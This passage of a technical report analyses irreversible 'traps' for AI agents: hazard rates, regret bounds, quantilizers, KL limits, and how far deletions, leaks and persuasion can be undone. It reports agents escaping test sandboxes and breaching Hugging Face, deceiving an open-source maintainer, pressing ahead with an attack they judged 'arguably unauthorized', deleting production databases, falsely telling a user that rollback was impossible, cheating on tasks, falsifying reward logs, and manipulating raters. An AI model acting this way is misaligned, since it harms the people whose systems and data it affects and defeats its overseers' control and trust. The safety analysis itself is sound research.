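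A constant hazard rate makes an irreversible event certain eventually, but a declining one may not, depending on how fast it declines. If the hazard rate at step t, ε_t, is 0.01/t², the agent has a 98.4% chance of surviving forever, because the later risks add up to so little. If ε_t is 0.01/t, an irreversible event is still certain eventually, but the agent has an 87% chance of surviving the first million steps.

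Even the agent with a 98.4% chance of surviving forever isn't no-regret. It has a 1.6% chance of falling, and if it does, it almost certainly falls early. Its expected regret therefore grows by up to 0.016 per step for as long as it runs. In general, if a fixed policy has probability p of getting trapped, its expected regret over t steps grows in proportion to pt.

A commenter on Kosoy's early work on delegation asked how an agent's regret could be sublinear if it always has some chance of falling into a trap. Kosoy replied that her theorem concerns a family of policies, one for each horizon t, and not the single fixed policy the commenter had in mind. An agent with a longer horizon is more careful from the start. Its chance of falling into a trap, p(t), goes to zero as t grows, so the expected loss, p(t) × t, can grow more slowly than t. In that version of delegation, the agent hands control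 to its mentor on the order of t^(2/3) times. Ignoring constants, this is 100 of the first 1,000 steps for an agent with a horizon of 1,000, and 10,000 of the first million for one with a horizon of a million.

Suppose the robot can inspect the side door before deciding whether to open it. Each inspection takes one step and halves the chance that it will mistake the staircase for the shortcut. After k inspections, that chance is 2^(−k). If a fallen robot loses one unit of reward per step, its expected regret is at most

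$$k + 2^{-k}\,T.$$

A robot that always makes ten inspections has a regret of up to about 990 over a million steps and 980,000 over a billion. A second robot chooses its number of inspections based on the number of steps. It makes 20 inspections for a million steps, with a regret of at most about 21, and 30 for a billion, with a regret of at most about 31. Both robots make all their inspections at the start, and the second does better only because it is given the number of steps in advance, which determines how much it could lose.

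This is a problem for deployed agents, because operators often don't decide in advance how long to run them. In a communicating world, a simple solution is the doubling trick, which Jaksch and colleagues use for one of their bounds. The algorithm plans for a short run and, when that run ends, starts again with a plan for one twice as long. Any mistakes during the short run affect only a small part of the total.

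The trick fails when there are traps. Suppose a robot that plans for 1,000 steps inspects a door ten times before opening it, and accepts about a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling. If its operator then extends the deployment to a million steps, an early fall also loses the added time. The robot can inspect later doors more times, but it can't undo the risk it took in opening the first one.

### What someone would have to measure

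Judging whether a particular deployment is close enough requires first choosing T, which should count all the steps that put the same thing at risk, even if many agents take them. Suppose 1,000 agents each run for a million steps with a hazard rate of 2 in 10 million per step. If each agent can ruin only its own work, about 180 of them will do so. If any agent can ruin something they all depend on, at least one almost certainly will.

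The other quantities are the learner's own hazard rate, how that rate changes as it learns, how long each kind of mistake takes to undo, and how much value the agent loses meanwhile. The diameter or bias span of the rest of the world determines the regret against which to compare these losses. Engineers can often estimate repair times from past repairs. The hazard rate is harder to estimate, partly because it isn't always obvious that an agent has fallen into a trap. One common approach is to train a program to tell whether a recording is running forwards or backwards, on the theory that irreversible events look wrong in reverse. *REVERSAL-BENCH* points out that this doesn't work for an agent that has stopped moving. A recording of a motionless robot looks the same in either direction, whether the robot is stuck at the bottom of the stairs or waiting for its next parcel.

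Verifying such a low hazard rate also takes a lot of testing. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a constant hazard rate is below 2 in 10 million takes 15 million steps without a fall, which is 15 times the length of the deployment. Showing that the chance of ruin during deployment is at most 1% takes 300 million. The operator needs a copy of the world that can be reset, because an agent with a hazard rate of exactly 2 in 10 million would have a 95% chance of falling at least once if the 15 million test steps were run in the real world.

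## Whether rates measured today carry over to more capable agents

Nobody seems to have published a hazard rate for deployed agents. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' agents using its Claude models. A tool call is a single action through software, such as running code or sending a message. Claude classified the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

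About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, where people can usually test an agent's work before releasing it. These figures are reassuring about agents used in late 2025 and early 2026. An operator who wants to rely on a regret guarantee also needs to know how often irreversible actions are disastrous, and whether that rate will change with the next model.

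### From irreversible to disastrous

Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Nobody can unsend the email, but it rarely costs the sender a substantial part of what they could have achieved, so it is rarely a trap. The study doesn't estimate how many of the 8,000 calls were disastrous. Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that 1 in 10,000 irreversible calls were. The hazard rate would then be

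$$0.008 \times 0.0001 = 0.0000008,$$

or 8 in 10 million per call. At that rate, an agent has a 55% chance of causing at least one disaster in a million calls. This is four times the rate that the example in the previous section could tolerate over a run of that length.

The sample is too small to confirm even this made-up figure. If someone had investigated all 8,000 irreversible calls and found no disasters, the 3/n rule would show only that fewer than about 1 in 2,700 such calls are disastrous.

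The calls that Claude classed as reversible matter too, because there are so many of them. If one in a million of those were disastrous, they would add more risk than the irreversible calls do in the hypothetical. Such errors are plausible because Anthropic could only examine each call on its own. Suppose an agent turns off a database's nightly backups, which are easy to turn back on. A month later it overwrites the database, which is normally harmless because there is a backup. Each call looks reversible, but together they destroy a month of data.

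The study has other limits. Some of the calls were probably simulated, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest-looking ones were security tests. Long tasks with many calls are overrepresented. The data come from one provider, whose own model classified them, and the 73% is an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent up to April 2026, but it focuses on whether people without coding experience can direct the agent. No other developer seems to have published a comparable figure for irreversible actions.

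### Less supervision on harder tasks

Anthropic measured these rates for agents and people working together, and people supervise less closely as agents take on harder work. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones.

This alone could raise the hazard rate. Suppose a person, when involved, catches nine out of ten disastrous calls. About 22% of disastrous calls would then get through on the simplest tasks and about 40% on the most complex ones, so the hazard rate would nearly double even if the agent attempted disastrous calls no more often.

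Some evidence points in the other direction. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The agent also stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This resembles asking a mentor, although Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

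### What agents did in tests in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills got out of their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

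OpenAI could repair some of the damage. When the agents' activity crashed an internal service early in July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and revoked the credentials the agents had obtained. But the agents had regained internet access by the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, and the break-in followed. The loss of privacy is harder to reverse, because deleting a public copy of private data doesn't remove copies that other people may have made.

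At the end of the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported.

*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it worked with GitHub, the platform involved, to remove what the agent had left behind. It also warned that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow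 and depended on a person being vigilant.

All of these actions were unauthorised, but none is known to have been a trap. They do show that agents can now reach systems and people their operators never meant them to affect.

### Why the tests do not give a deployment rate

The rate of about 8% (10 of 122 runs) is not the chance that a deployed agent will do something similar, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope. OpenAI also used weaker safeguards than in its public products and set some tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board they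 had improvised.

AISI's runs were also not independent. One agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity. AISI is unsure when the agents understood that they were affecting the real world.

A deployment rate has at least three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{rate per run} = {} & P(\text{the agent meets such a situation}) \\ & \times P(\text{it acts without authorisation there}) \\ & \times P(\text{safeguards fail to stop it}).\end{aligned}$$

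The 8% is at best an estimate of the second part, for one exercise. If one deployed run in 1,000 presents a similar situation and safeguards miss one unauthorised action in ten, about 8 unauthorised actions get past the safeguards per million runs. If such situations arise in one run in 100,000 and safeguards miss one action in 100, the rate is about 8 per billion. Both pairs of assumptions seem plausible, and the resulting rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

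OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a section heading that the company's production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. But detection helps only if someone responds. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. A count of known incidents may therefore be too low for both deployed agents and agents in tests.

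### Accident or intention?

So far this report has mostly treated traps as accidents. In a written exchange with Kosoy about delegative reinforcement learning, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called it extremely unlikely that an AI system would take an irreversible catastrophic action by accident. He was much more worried about a system that works against people and takes such an action intentionally.

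If Shah is right, a low rate of accidents today is weak evidence about the future. Better knowledge should make an agent less likely to cause harm by mistake, but it also helps an agent that has a reason to cause harm deliberately.

Kosoy replied that most intentional catastrophes can be regarded as ignorance from a suitable point of view. One of her examples is a "corrupt" state, in which the reward the agent receives no longer matches what its designers intended. Suppose the delivery robot is rewarded according to a delivery log and discovers that it can edit the log. The robot may be uncertain whether false entries are worth anything, just as it was uncertain where the side door led, so filling the log with them can be regarded as ignorance even though it looks like a deliberate attack on its owner.

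She fixes this by replacing every corrupt state in each hypothesis with an inescapable state whose reward is zero. Falsifying the log is then a trap under some hypotheses, and the mentor never does it, so the robot hands over control instead of falsifying the log.

Her other example is a hypothesis that acts like an agent with its own aims. It predicts correctly for a long time, then makes false predictions that would lead the robot into a disaster. At that point the hypothesis disagrees with the others about a critical action, so the robot asks the mentor, and the mentor's answer counts against the hypothesis. Kosoy allowed for an exception when something harmful arises inside the agent's own computations and acts outside the agent's normal inputs and outputs.

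Shah found this reasonable at a high level but thought that the main difficulty was having the right hypotheses. In his example, an AI system builds a complicated gadget, and the mentor doesn't recognise that it is a self-replicating robot that turns everything into paperclips. Kosoy again relied on the mentor's diary, where the system would have to explain the gadget before building it. She admitted that this isn't enough protection from manipulation, because the system could write down every argument for the gadget that the mentor might think of and none against it.

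The Hugging Face breach gives each of them some support. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that the agents had also partly misunderstood their test. Some already had the right answer but thought they also had to prove how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't require that proof, so breaking in didn't help them.

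But an agent also reasoned beforehand that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. Knowing more about Hugging Face's servers would not have fixed that. In Kosoy's terms, the agents were ignorant of what their designers wanted, or at least did not treat the designers' wishes as a reason to stop. An agent that asked a reliable mentor at that point would probably have received a clear no. An agent that asks for help also has to know whose answer counts. OpenAI describes another agent that paused over whether to run unauthorised code, but a different agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

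### When more optimisation raises the hazard

Whether the hazard rate rises with capability depends largely on how well traps score on whatever the agent is pursuing. A simple model from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), called a Boltzmann optimizer, makes this clear. It starts with a baseline distribution over outcomes and shifts probability towards those with higher scores:

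$$P_\lambda(x) \;\propto\; P_0(x)\, e^{\lambda g(x)}$$

Here P₀ is the baseline, g(x) is the score of outcome x, and λ measures optimising power. When λ is zero, the probabilities stay at the baseline. Suppose the baseline gives a trap a probability of one in a million, and all other outcomes share one score. The table shows the trap's probability if its score is one point higher or lower than the rest.

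| Optimising power (λ) | Trap scores one point higher | Trap scores one point lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 5 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 150 million |
| 10 | 2% | 1 in 22 billion |
| 20 | 99.8% | 1 in 490 trillion |

Falling down the stairs belongs in the right-hand column, since a robot whose goal is to deliver parcels gets better at avoiding falls as it improves. An action that harms people but raises the agent's score belongs in the middle column. A few thousand tests of the agent at λ = 5 would probably never reveal the trap, but the same agent at λ = 20 would almost always fall into it.

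Several theoretical papers give reasons to worry about the middle column. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* concludes that a score can have strong guarantees about how well it matches human values and still lead to catastrophe in the limit of optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies a reward function that carries no information about what people want. In the scenarios it considers, optimising such a reward very probably leaves people much worse off than they are now, even though the agent isn't aiming to harm them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation will become harmful.

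These results are about models and don't establish how often real traps score well. OpenAI provides more direct evidence, at least about unauthorised actions. It reports that its models have cheated on tasks in more complex ways as they have become more capable. The agents behind most of the breach also used unusually large amounts of reasoning, and some pursued riskier strategies as they reasoned for longer. That looks like the middle column, with reasoning in place of λ, but OpenAI studied the incident after it happened, so other differences between the agents may explain part of the pattern.

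### Limiting how far an agent departs from the baseline

If more optimisation can raise the hazard, one response is to limit how far an agent departs from a baseline, as Kosoy's condition of effective reversibility requires. She told Shah that an agent kept close to its mentor in this way would act like the mentor on their best day.

The k-fold bound on trap risk, introduced with that condition, needs only one step of proof. The chance of a trap is the sum of the chances of all the courses of events that contain one, and each of these is at most k times as likely as under the baseline, so

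$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{trap}) = \sum_{x \in \text{trap}} P_{\text{new}}(x) \;\le\; \sum_{x \in \text{trap}} k\,P_{\text{base}}(x) = k\,P_{\text{base}}(\text{trap}).$$

If k is 1,000, a baseline risk of one in a million becomes at most one in a thousand. The bound doesn't require anyone to know what the traps are. It also holds regardless of the agent's capability or goals, so it covers the intentional catastrophes Shah describes as well as accidents.

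A quantilizer is an agent designed to satisfy this bound. Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that aims only to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions people might take by how well each action scores, then picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely people are to take each one. If q is 0.001, the quantilizer is at most 1,000 times as likely as people are to take any given action.

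Choosing the best of 1,000 attempts by a person has the same limit, because an outcome can't be chosen unless it occurs in at least one of them. If each attempt is a day's work, the bound allows an agent with k = 1,000 to do roughly as well as a person does on their best day in nearly three years.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the score leaves out a harm whose expected size under the baseline is c, the expected harm from the quantilizer is at most c/q. This guarantee fails if the score may also leave out benefits of unlimited size, because the quantilizer could lose those by departing from what people do. An agent that takes actions with no chance of occurring under the baseline has no limit on its losses.

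Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. They did better than agents that maximised the score, but only the most selective quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation of human players, and only in one game. In the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The bound may therefore remove much of the advantage that made the agent worth building.

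### Where the k-fold bound stops helping

The factor k covers the agent's whole run. If k is 1,000 and the run lasts a million steps, an agent that spreads its departure from the baseline evenly can make its chosen actions only about 1.000007 times as likely as the baseline does at each step. It can instead depart much further at a few important decisions and follow the baseline the rest of the time. Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends Taylor's idea from single actions to policies and gives an algorithm for choosing a policy under a related limit. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP, so finding such a policy isn't fundamentally harder than finding the best one.

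The baseline risk also accumulates over time. If people have a one in a million chance of a disaster each day, their risk over 1,000 days is about one in a thousand, and multiplying that by 1,000 gives a useless bound of about 100%. Calculating the bound also requires knowing the baseline risk. *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open how designers would estimate the expected error or decide how much risk to accept.

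Another problem is that designers usually have only a model of what people do. Suppose people have walked past the side door 1,000 times without opening it. This record doesn't prove that they never would, so a model trained on it might put the chance of their opening the door at 1 in 1,000. With k at 1,000, the robot can open the door every time, even if the true chance is zero, because the bound applies to the model's estimate.

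Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove a related result for KL divergence, which developers commonly use to keep language models close to a baseline. KL divergence limits the average logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the baseline's, which is a much weaker limit than one on the largest ratio. With a KL divergence of 10, an event that has a one in a million chance under the baseline can have a 76% chance under the new policy.

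The theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator of trusted people. When something simple but unprecedented happens, the imitator assigns some probability to people switching to a simple new behaviour. An agent can exploit this uncertainty to pursue nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator, even if the people would never act that way. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. More capable agents are likely to cause many such events themselves.

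Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With a total KL allowance of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and silence counted as neutral. Another language model judged the original teacher's behaviour to be better in 89% of comparisons. The experiment shows that an agent can stay close to a model of human behaviour while doing something people would hardly ever do, though the result was bad rather than catastrophic and the experiment doesn't test the whole theorem.

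Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the people it imitates assigns to that action, and it assigns the remaining probability to asking for help. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator means staying at least as close to the people. This is similar to Kosoy's check that every remaining hypothesis permits an action. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, even approximately.

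### What evidence would settle it

The most useful experiment would give successive models the same tasks, permissions and safeguards in a world that can be reset, and record how often each does serious damage. AISI's runs with seven models are a step towards this, but they contain too few independent events. The experiment should also include impossible tasks and vary how long each model can reason. A second version should let permissions grow as they would in practice, because a model that is safer with any fixed set of permissions may still be more dangerous once people trust it with more.

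Testers could separate Shah's worry from accidents by telling the agent which actions are irreversible and which its operator forbids. If the damage then nearly disappears, and stays rare in more capable models, ignorance was the main cause. Better knowledge won't be enough to prevent the damage if the agent does it anyway. AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people or misusing their internet access, so its results don't distinguish well between these explanations.

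Some dangers may not show up even in a good experiment. *Embedded Agency* points out that when an agent's optimisation works against its designers, the problem may not appear until the optimisation is powerful enough. A hazard rate that falls across five generations of models is evidence that accidents are becoming rarer, but the sixth generation may be the first able to carry out a harmful plan.

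For deployed agents, developers would need to link individual calls into complete tasks, record which model made each call, and check the outcomes of a sample of irreversible calls. If the hazard rate really were 8 in 10 million calls, they would need about 30 million calls from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model had doubled it. The older model alone would cause about 23 disasters over its 30 million calls.

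Developers would therefore have to count near misses, such as unauthorised attempts that fail. These are more common than disasters, so changes in their rate are easier to detect, but a more capable agent may succeed in a larger share of its attempts. If one model makes 100 attempts and succeeds once, and its successor makes 50 and succeeds ten times, disasters increase tenfold even though attempts halve.

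## What can be undone, by whom and at what cost

How often an agent's mistakes turn into disasters depends partly on what people can repair afterwards. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring exactly what an agent changed. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider must have seen the change or acted on it. A deleted file with a good backup usually meets all three conditions, but a leaked medical record fails the third, and a death fails the second because nobody can reverse it.

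### Deaths

Suppose an AI system schedules ambulances in a city, and one of its mistakes kills a patient. An MDP of that patient's life contains a trap, because no policy leads back from death. An MDP of the city might record only the number of residents, which falls by one and rises again with the next birth. An MDP of the ambulance service might record only the vehicles and their positions, and so omit the death. These models differ in what they count as a state and what they reward.

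Let the reward at each step be the average well-being of the city's N residents, with each person's well-being between 0 and 1. If someone whose well-being would have been 1 dies at the start, then over T steps

$$\text{Regret}_{\text{person}} = T, \qquad \text{Regret}_{\text{city}} = \frac{T}{N}.$$

When one resident of a city of a million dies, the city loses 0.0001% of what it could have had, which is far too little to be a trap. If the model also lets a newborn take the dead person's place in the average, regret stops growing and the death counts as an ordinary loss.

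The averaging relies on an unstated ethical assumption that a gain to one person can make up for a loss to another. One scheduler might reduce every resident's well-being by a millionth, while another kills one resident and leaves the rest unharmed. Both have the same regret, but most people would consider them very different, because the person who dies doesn't benefit from the well-being the others keep. People also disagree about whether a new person can make up for the loss of an existing one. Designers take a position on both questions when they choose the reward, before anyone calculates regret.

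Another option is to measure the regret of the person who fares worst. But two equally good ambulance schedules will usually save different patients, so each schedule would have nearly the worst possible regret when compared with the other.

The scheduler keeps running and receiving reward after a patient dies. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an agent's destruction could mean that all its future rewards are 0, or that its actions no longer affect its observations and rewards, but a patient's death has neither effect on the scheduler. The death is therefore a trap in the scheduler's MDP only if its designers made the reward reflect the loss.

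The city's loss stays small only while it can replace the people who die. If a doctor dies, the hospital can hire another, and universities can train more. If an epidemic kills most of the country's doctors at once, training replacements could take decades, with few people left to teach them. Such an epidemic would be a trap for each person who died and at least a quasi-trap for the city.

### Robots that practise without resets

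Broken equipment raises fewer ethical problems, because its owner can often repair or replace it. Research on robots that practise without anyone resetting the scene gives some idea of how much help they still need.

In *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning*, Gupta and Yu (2021) taught a robot to handle objects by giving it several tasks that could reset one another. For example, picking an object up sets up the task of putting it down, and vice versa. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) report in *Practice Is Not Free* that the robot hand trained this way for more than 60 hours without human resets. During that time, its world behaved like a communicating one, but the researchers had chosen the tasks to make that possible.

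Telrandhe and Sharma ran a similar experiment with a cheap robot arm that moved a cube into a tray and back out again. Over 51 minutes of robot time, it succeeded in 58 of 79 attempts. People intervened 11 times and spent about five minutes helping, partly to set up the cube at the start of sessions. The researchers also had to repair a wrist joint between sessions. The test was very small, with five sessions, one arm and one object.

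A failed attempt took at most about 48 seconds, and the arm could usually try again. But when it knocked the cube out of reach, it was in a trap, because it could do nothing more by itself. With a person nearby, this caused only a short delay, which took at most about 130 seconds of the person's time.

Robots can learn when to ask for help. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a learner that predicts which states are irreversible and requests an intervention. It needed about 750 resets to reach its final performance, and its requests levelled off during training. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested a newer method on five tasks with a real robot arm. People intervened on a 57% smaller share of steps than with an earlier method.

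These results support the idea that learners can cope with mistakes when someone is available to repair them. They are much weaker evidence about a robot that can burn down a workshop, because putting a cube back on a table is a very easy repair.

### Deleted data

Software agents have caused more expensive accidents. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reviews the first three cases in the table. The fourth comes from *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, and the last from *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware).

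| Case | What the agent deleted | What people got back |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An app's production database, during a freeze on changes | The data, through the platform's rollback feature |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | 2.5 years of records and their automatic snapshots | The data, about a day later, from a snapshot that Amazon held internally |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A storage volume holding the database and its backups | The data, from the hosting provider's own backups |
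| A developer using Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | A production database that the agent mistook for a test one | Part of the data, from backups |
| Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Reportedly, the finished edit of a television season | Only the raw footage, because the backup system failed |

A day-long outage is an ordinary loss for most businesses. The television edit is closer to a quasi-trap, because the editors can recut the season but have lost months of work. In the fourth case, the data that the backups missed is probably gone for good, and whether that makes it a trap depends on how much that data was worth.

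An agent may be wrong about whether its mistake can be undone. After the Replit deletion, the agent wrongly told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged this claim. If he had believed it and rebuilt the database from scratch, he would have turned a small loss into a large one.

How much of an agent's damage is permanent also depends on the software it works with. Kaya and colleagues gave six small AI models tasks containing hidden dangers on nine kinds of database. With default settings and no extra backups, permanent loss of protected data ranged from none in 432 trials on Cassandra to 15% of trials on two other databases. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, so a deletion that could be permanent on another database can be undone. These rates don't rank the databases fairly, because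 more than half of the losses involved only a spare copy of one table, and the test setup disabled a log that might have helped one of the other databases recover.

Kaya and colleagues also ran a script that made 22 typical mistakes on four common databases. The minimum backup each vendor recommends was enough to undo every loss of protected data. This is strong evidence that known methods can make deletion reversible when someone has set them up properly and uses them promptly.

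*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose recoverability was known, 40% could not be fully undone, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to fix.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examines 128 reports of people using recovery features such as undo, saved checkpoints and logs. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully worked in one of 15 reports. In one failure, an undo command also removed changes the user had made but not yet saved to the project's history.

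Neither set of percentages measures how often undo fails, because people rarely file a report when it works. Hapuarachchi also notes that 98 of the 128 reports rest only on GitHub issues. But the reports show that an undo button doesn't necessarily make a product reversible in the sense that matters for regret.

Waiting also makes recovery harder. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone else edits a file after an agent has changed it. Restoring the old version returns the file to exactly how it was before the agent acted, but erases the other person's work. In an MDP that includes only the original file, this would count as a complete recovery. In a busy company, people want the state they would be in if the agent had never made the mistake, which no backup contains.

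### Leaked information

Restoring a system doesn't erase what someone has learned from it. Zhong and colleagues found that leaks of secrets made up 17% of the incidents and attacks they classified, and point out that a leaked credential "cannot be unread". A person can still change a leaked password so that the thief's copy no longer works.

Changing a stolen password works only if it happens before the thief uses the password. In one of the database experiments, Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password where agents might find it. One model saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them. In the scripted tests, some mistakes created new administrator accounts. Restoring the data on two of the databases left such an account in place, so a company could recover every record while an intruder still had administrator access.

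Leaked medical records are different because a patient can't replace a diagnosis. A hospital can close the leak, pay compensation and ask websites to delete copies, but it can't make an employer or neighbour forget what they read. The same leak may be an ordinary cost for the hospital and a trap for a patient who loses a career because of it.

A published method for causing mass harm could be a trap for everyone. Suppose it adds 0.1% per year to the chance of a catastrophe. Over 50 years, that comes to

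$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%.$$

Deleting the original page would do little to undo the publication of a harmful method. People might develop a defence that makes the method useless, but that could take years, and nobody knows in advance whether it will work. A regret calculation that stops a month after publication would leave out nearly all of the expected harm.

Waghmare and Sufi's rating system puts any tool that deliberately sends content to outsiders in its least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the message later. This is a sensible default for a permission system, but it is far too broad as a definition of a trap, because it would count the customer emails in Anthropic's study as traps.

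*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records of AI agent failures, distinguishes leaks that happened from leaks that someone has shown to be possible. In one case, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an attacker. The registry lists this as demonstrated rather than realised because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

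### Changed beliefs

Beliefs can recover without anybody restoring them, because the effect of a conversation fades. The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with a total of 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured how far text conversations shifted people's views on British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI system or a human persuader. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

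Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated their views again. Among them, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the fourth experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

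Shorter studies find more of the effect still in place. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate shift in British adults' political views remained after a month. Two experiments with two-week follow-ups found no fading at all:

- *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people whose conversations with AI were meant to make them more aware that they might be wrong. The effect after two weeks was almost identical to the immediate one.
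- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to change people's moral judgements. The average shift was larger after two weeks than immediately afterwards, but only about 50 people took part.

These studies measured different things, so they don't fit on a single curve. If they did, the curve would fall quickly and then flatten. An effect that lost 60% of its strength every month would be almost gone after ten months, but about 14% of the effect remained in the longest study. Part of the change may be close to permanent, although it was small.

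A single persuasive conversation therefore looks like an ordinary cost. Repeated conversations could be more serious. Suppose each one shifts a belief by 10 points, 40% of any shift remains after a month, and the person has one such conversation a month. If the effects simply add up, the shift just after each conversation approaches

$$10 \times (1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + \cdots) = \frac{10}{1-0.4} \approx 16.7 \text{ points},$$

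and never falls below about 6.7 points between conversations. The person would recover only after the conversations stopped. Nobody in these studies talked to a persuasive AI system every month for years, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

People also act on beliefs that later fade. Someone might quit a job or vote for a law, and the effects can last long after they change their mind back.

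### When the judge changes

An agent that changes a person's beliefs creates a further problem if that person also provides its reward. Suppose a user rates a news assistant's summaries every day, giving careful ones 0.6 and sensational ones 0.3. In a few persuasive conversations, the assistant could teach the user to prefer sensational summaries and rate them 0.9.

| Assistant | Daily regret by the ratings it receives | Daily regret by the user's original ratings |
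|---|---|---|
| Keeps writing careful summaries | 0.3 | 0 |
| Persuades the user, then writes sensational ones | About 0 | 0.3 |

The manipulative assistant is nearly perfect when judged by the ratings it receives. Regret measures how far an assistant falls short of the best policy, and the best policy for collecting high ratings also manipulates the user. If a no-regret theorem applied here, its proof would be correct but about the wrong reward, and it would imply that the assistant learns to manipulate the user for nearly the highest ratings possible.

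An operator can usually investigate other kinds of damage by asking someone what went wrong, but a persuaded user may sincerely say that the assistant has improved. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were bad at noticing when they had been misled. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. This finding adds to the worry about agents manipulating their mentors.

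Continuing to use the user's original ratings doesn't fully solve the problem, because people can have good reasons to change their minds. Someone who becomes more willing to admit mistakes after talking to a chatbot may be glad of the change. A regret theorem doesn't determine which influences are legitimate, so designers have to decide that before they can calculate regret.

Changing preferences can also affect how willing an agent is to take irreversible actions. *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (Mayer, 2024) studied a robot that helped a person in very small simulated worlds and could permanently remove routes between places. When the person acted randomly or only roughly optimally, the robot removed more routes as the person's goal moved more often. It rarely removed any when the person acted perfectly optimally. Mayer varied how often the goal moved, so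 the study doesn't test an agent that changes the person's goal by persuasion.

### Who supplies the reversibility

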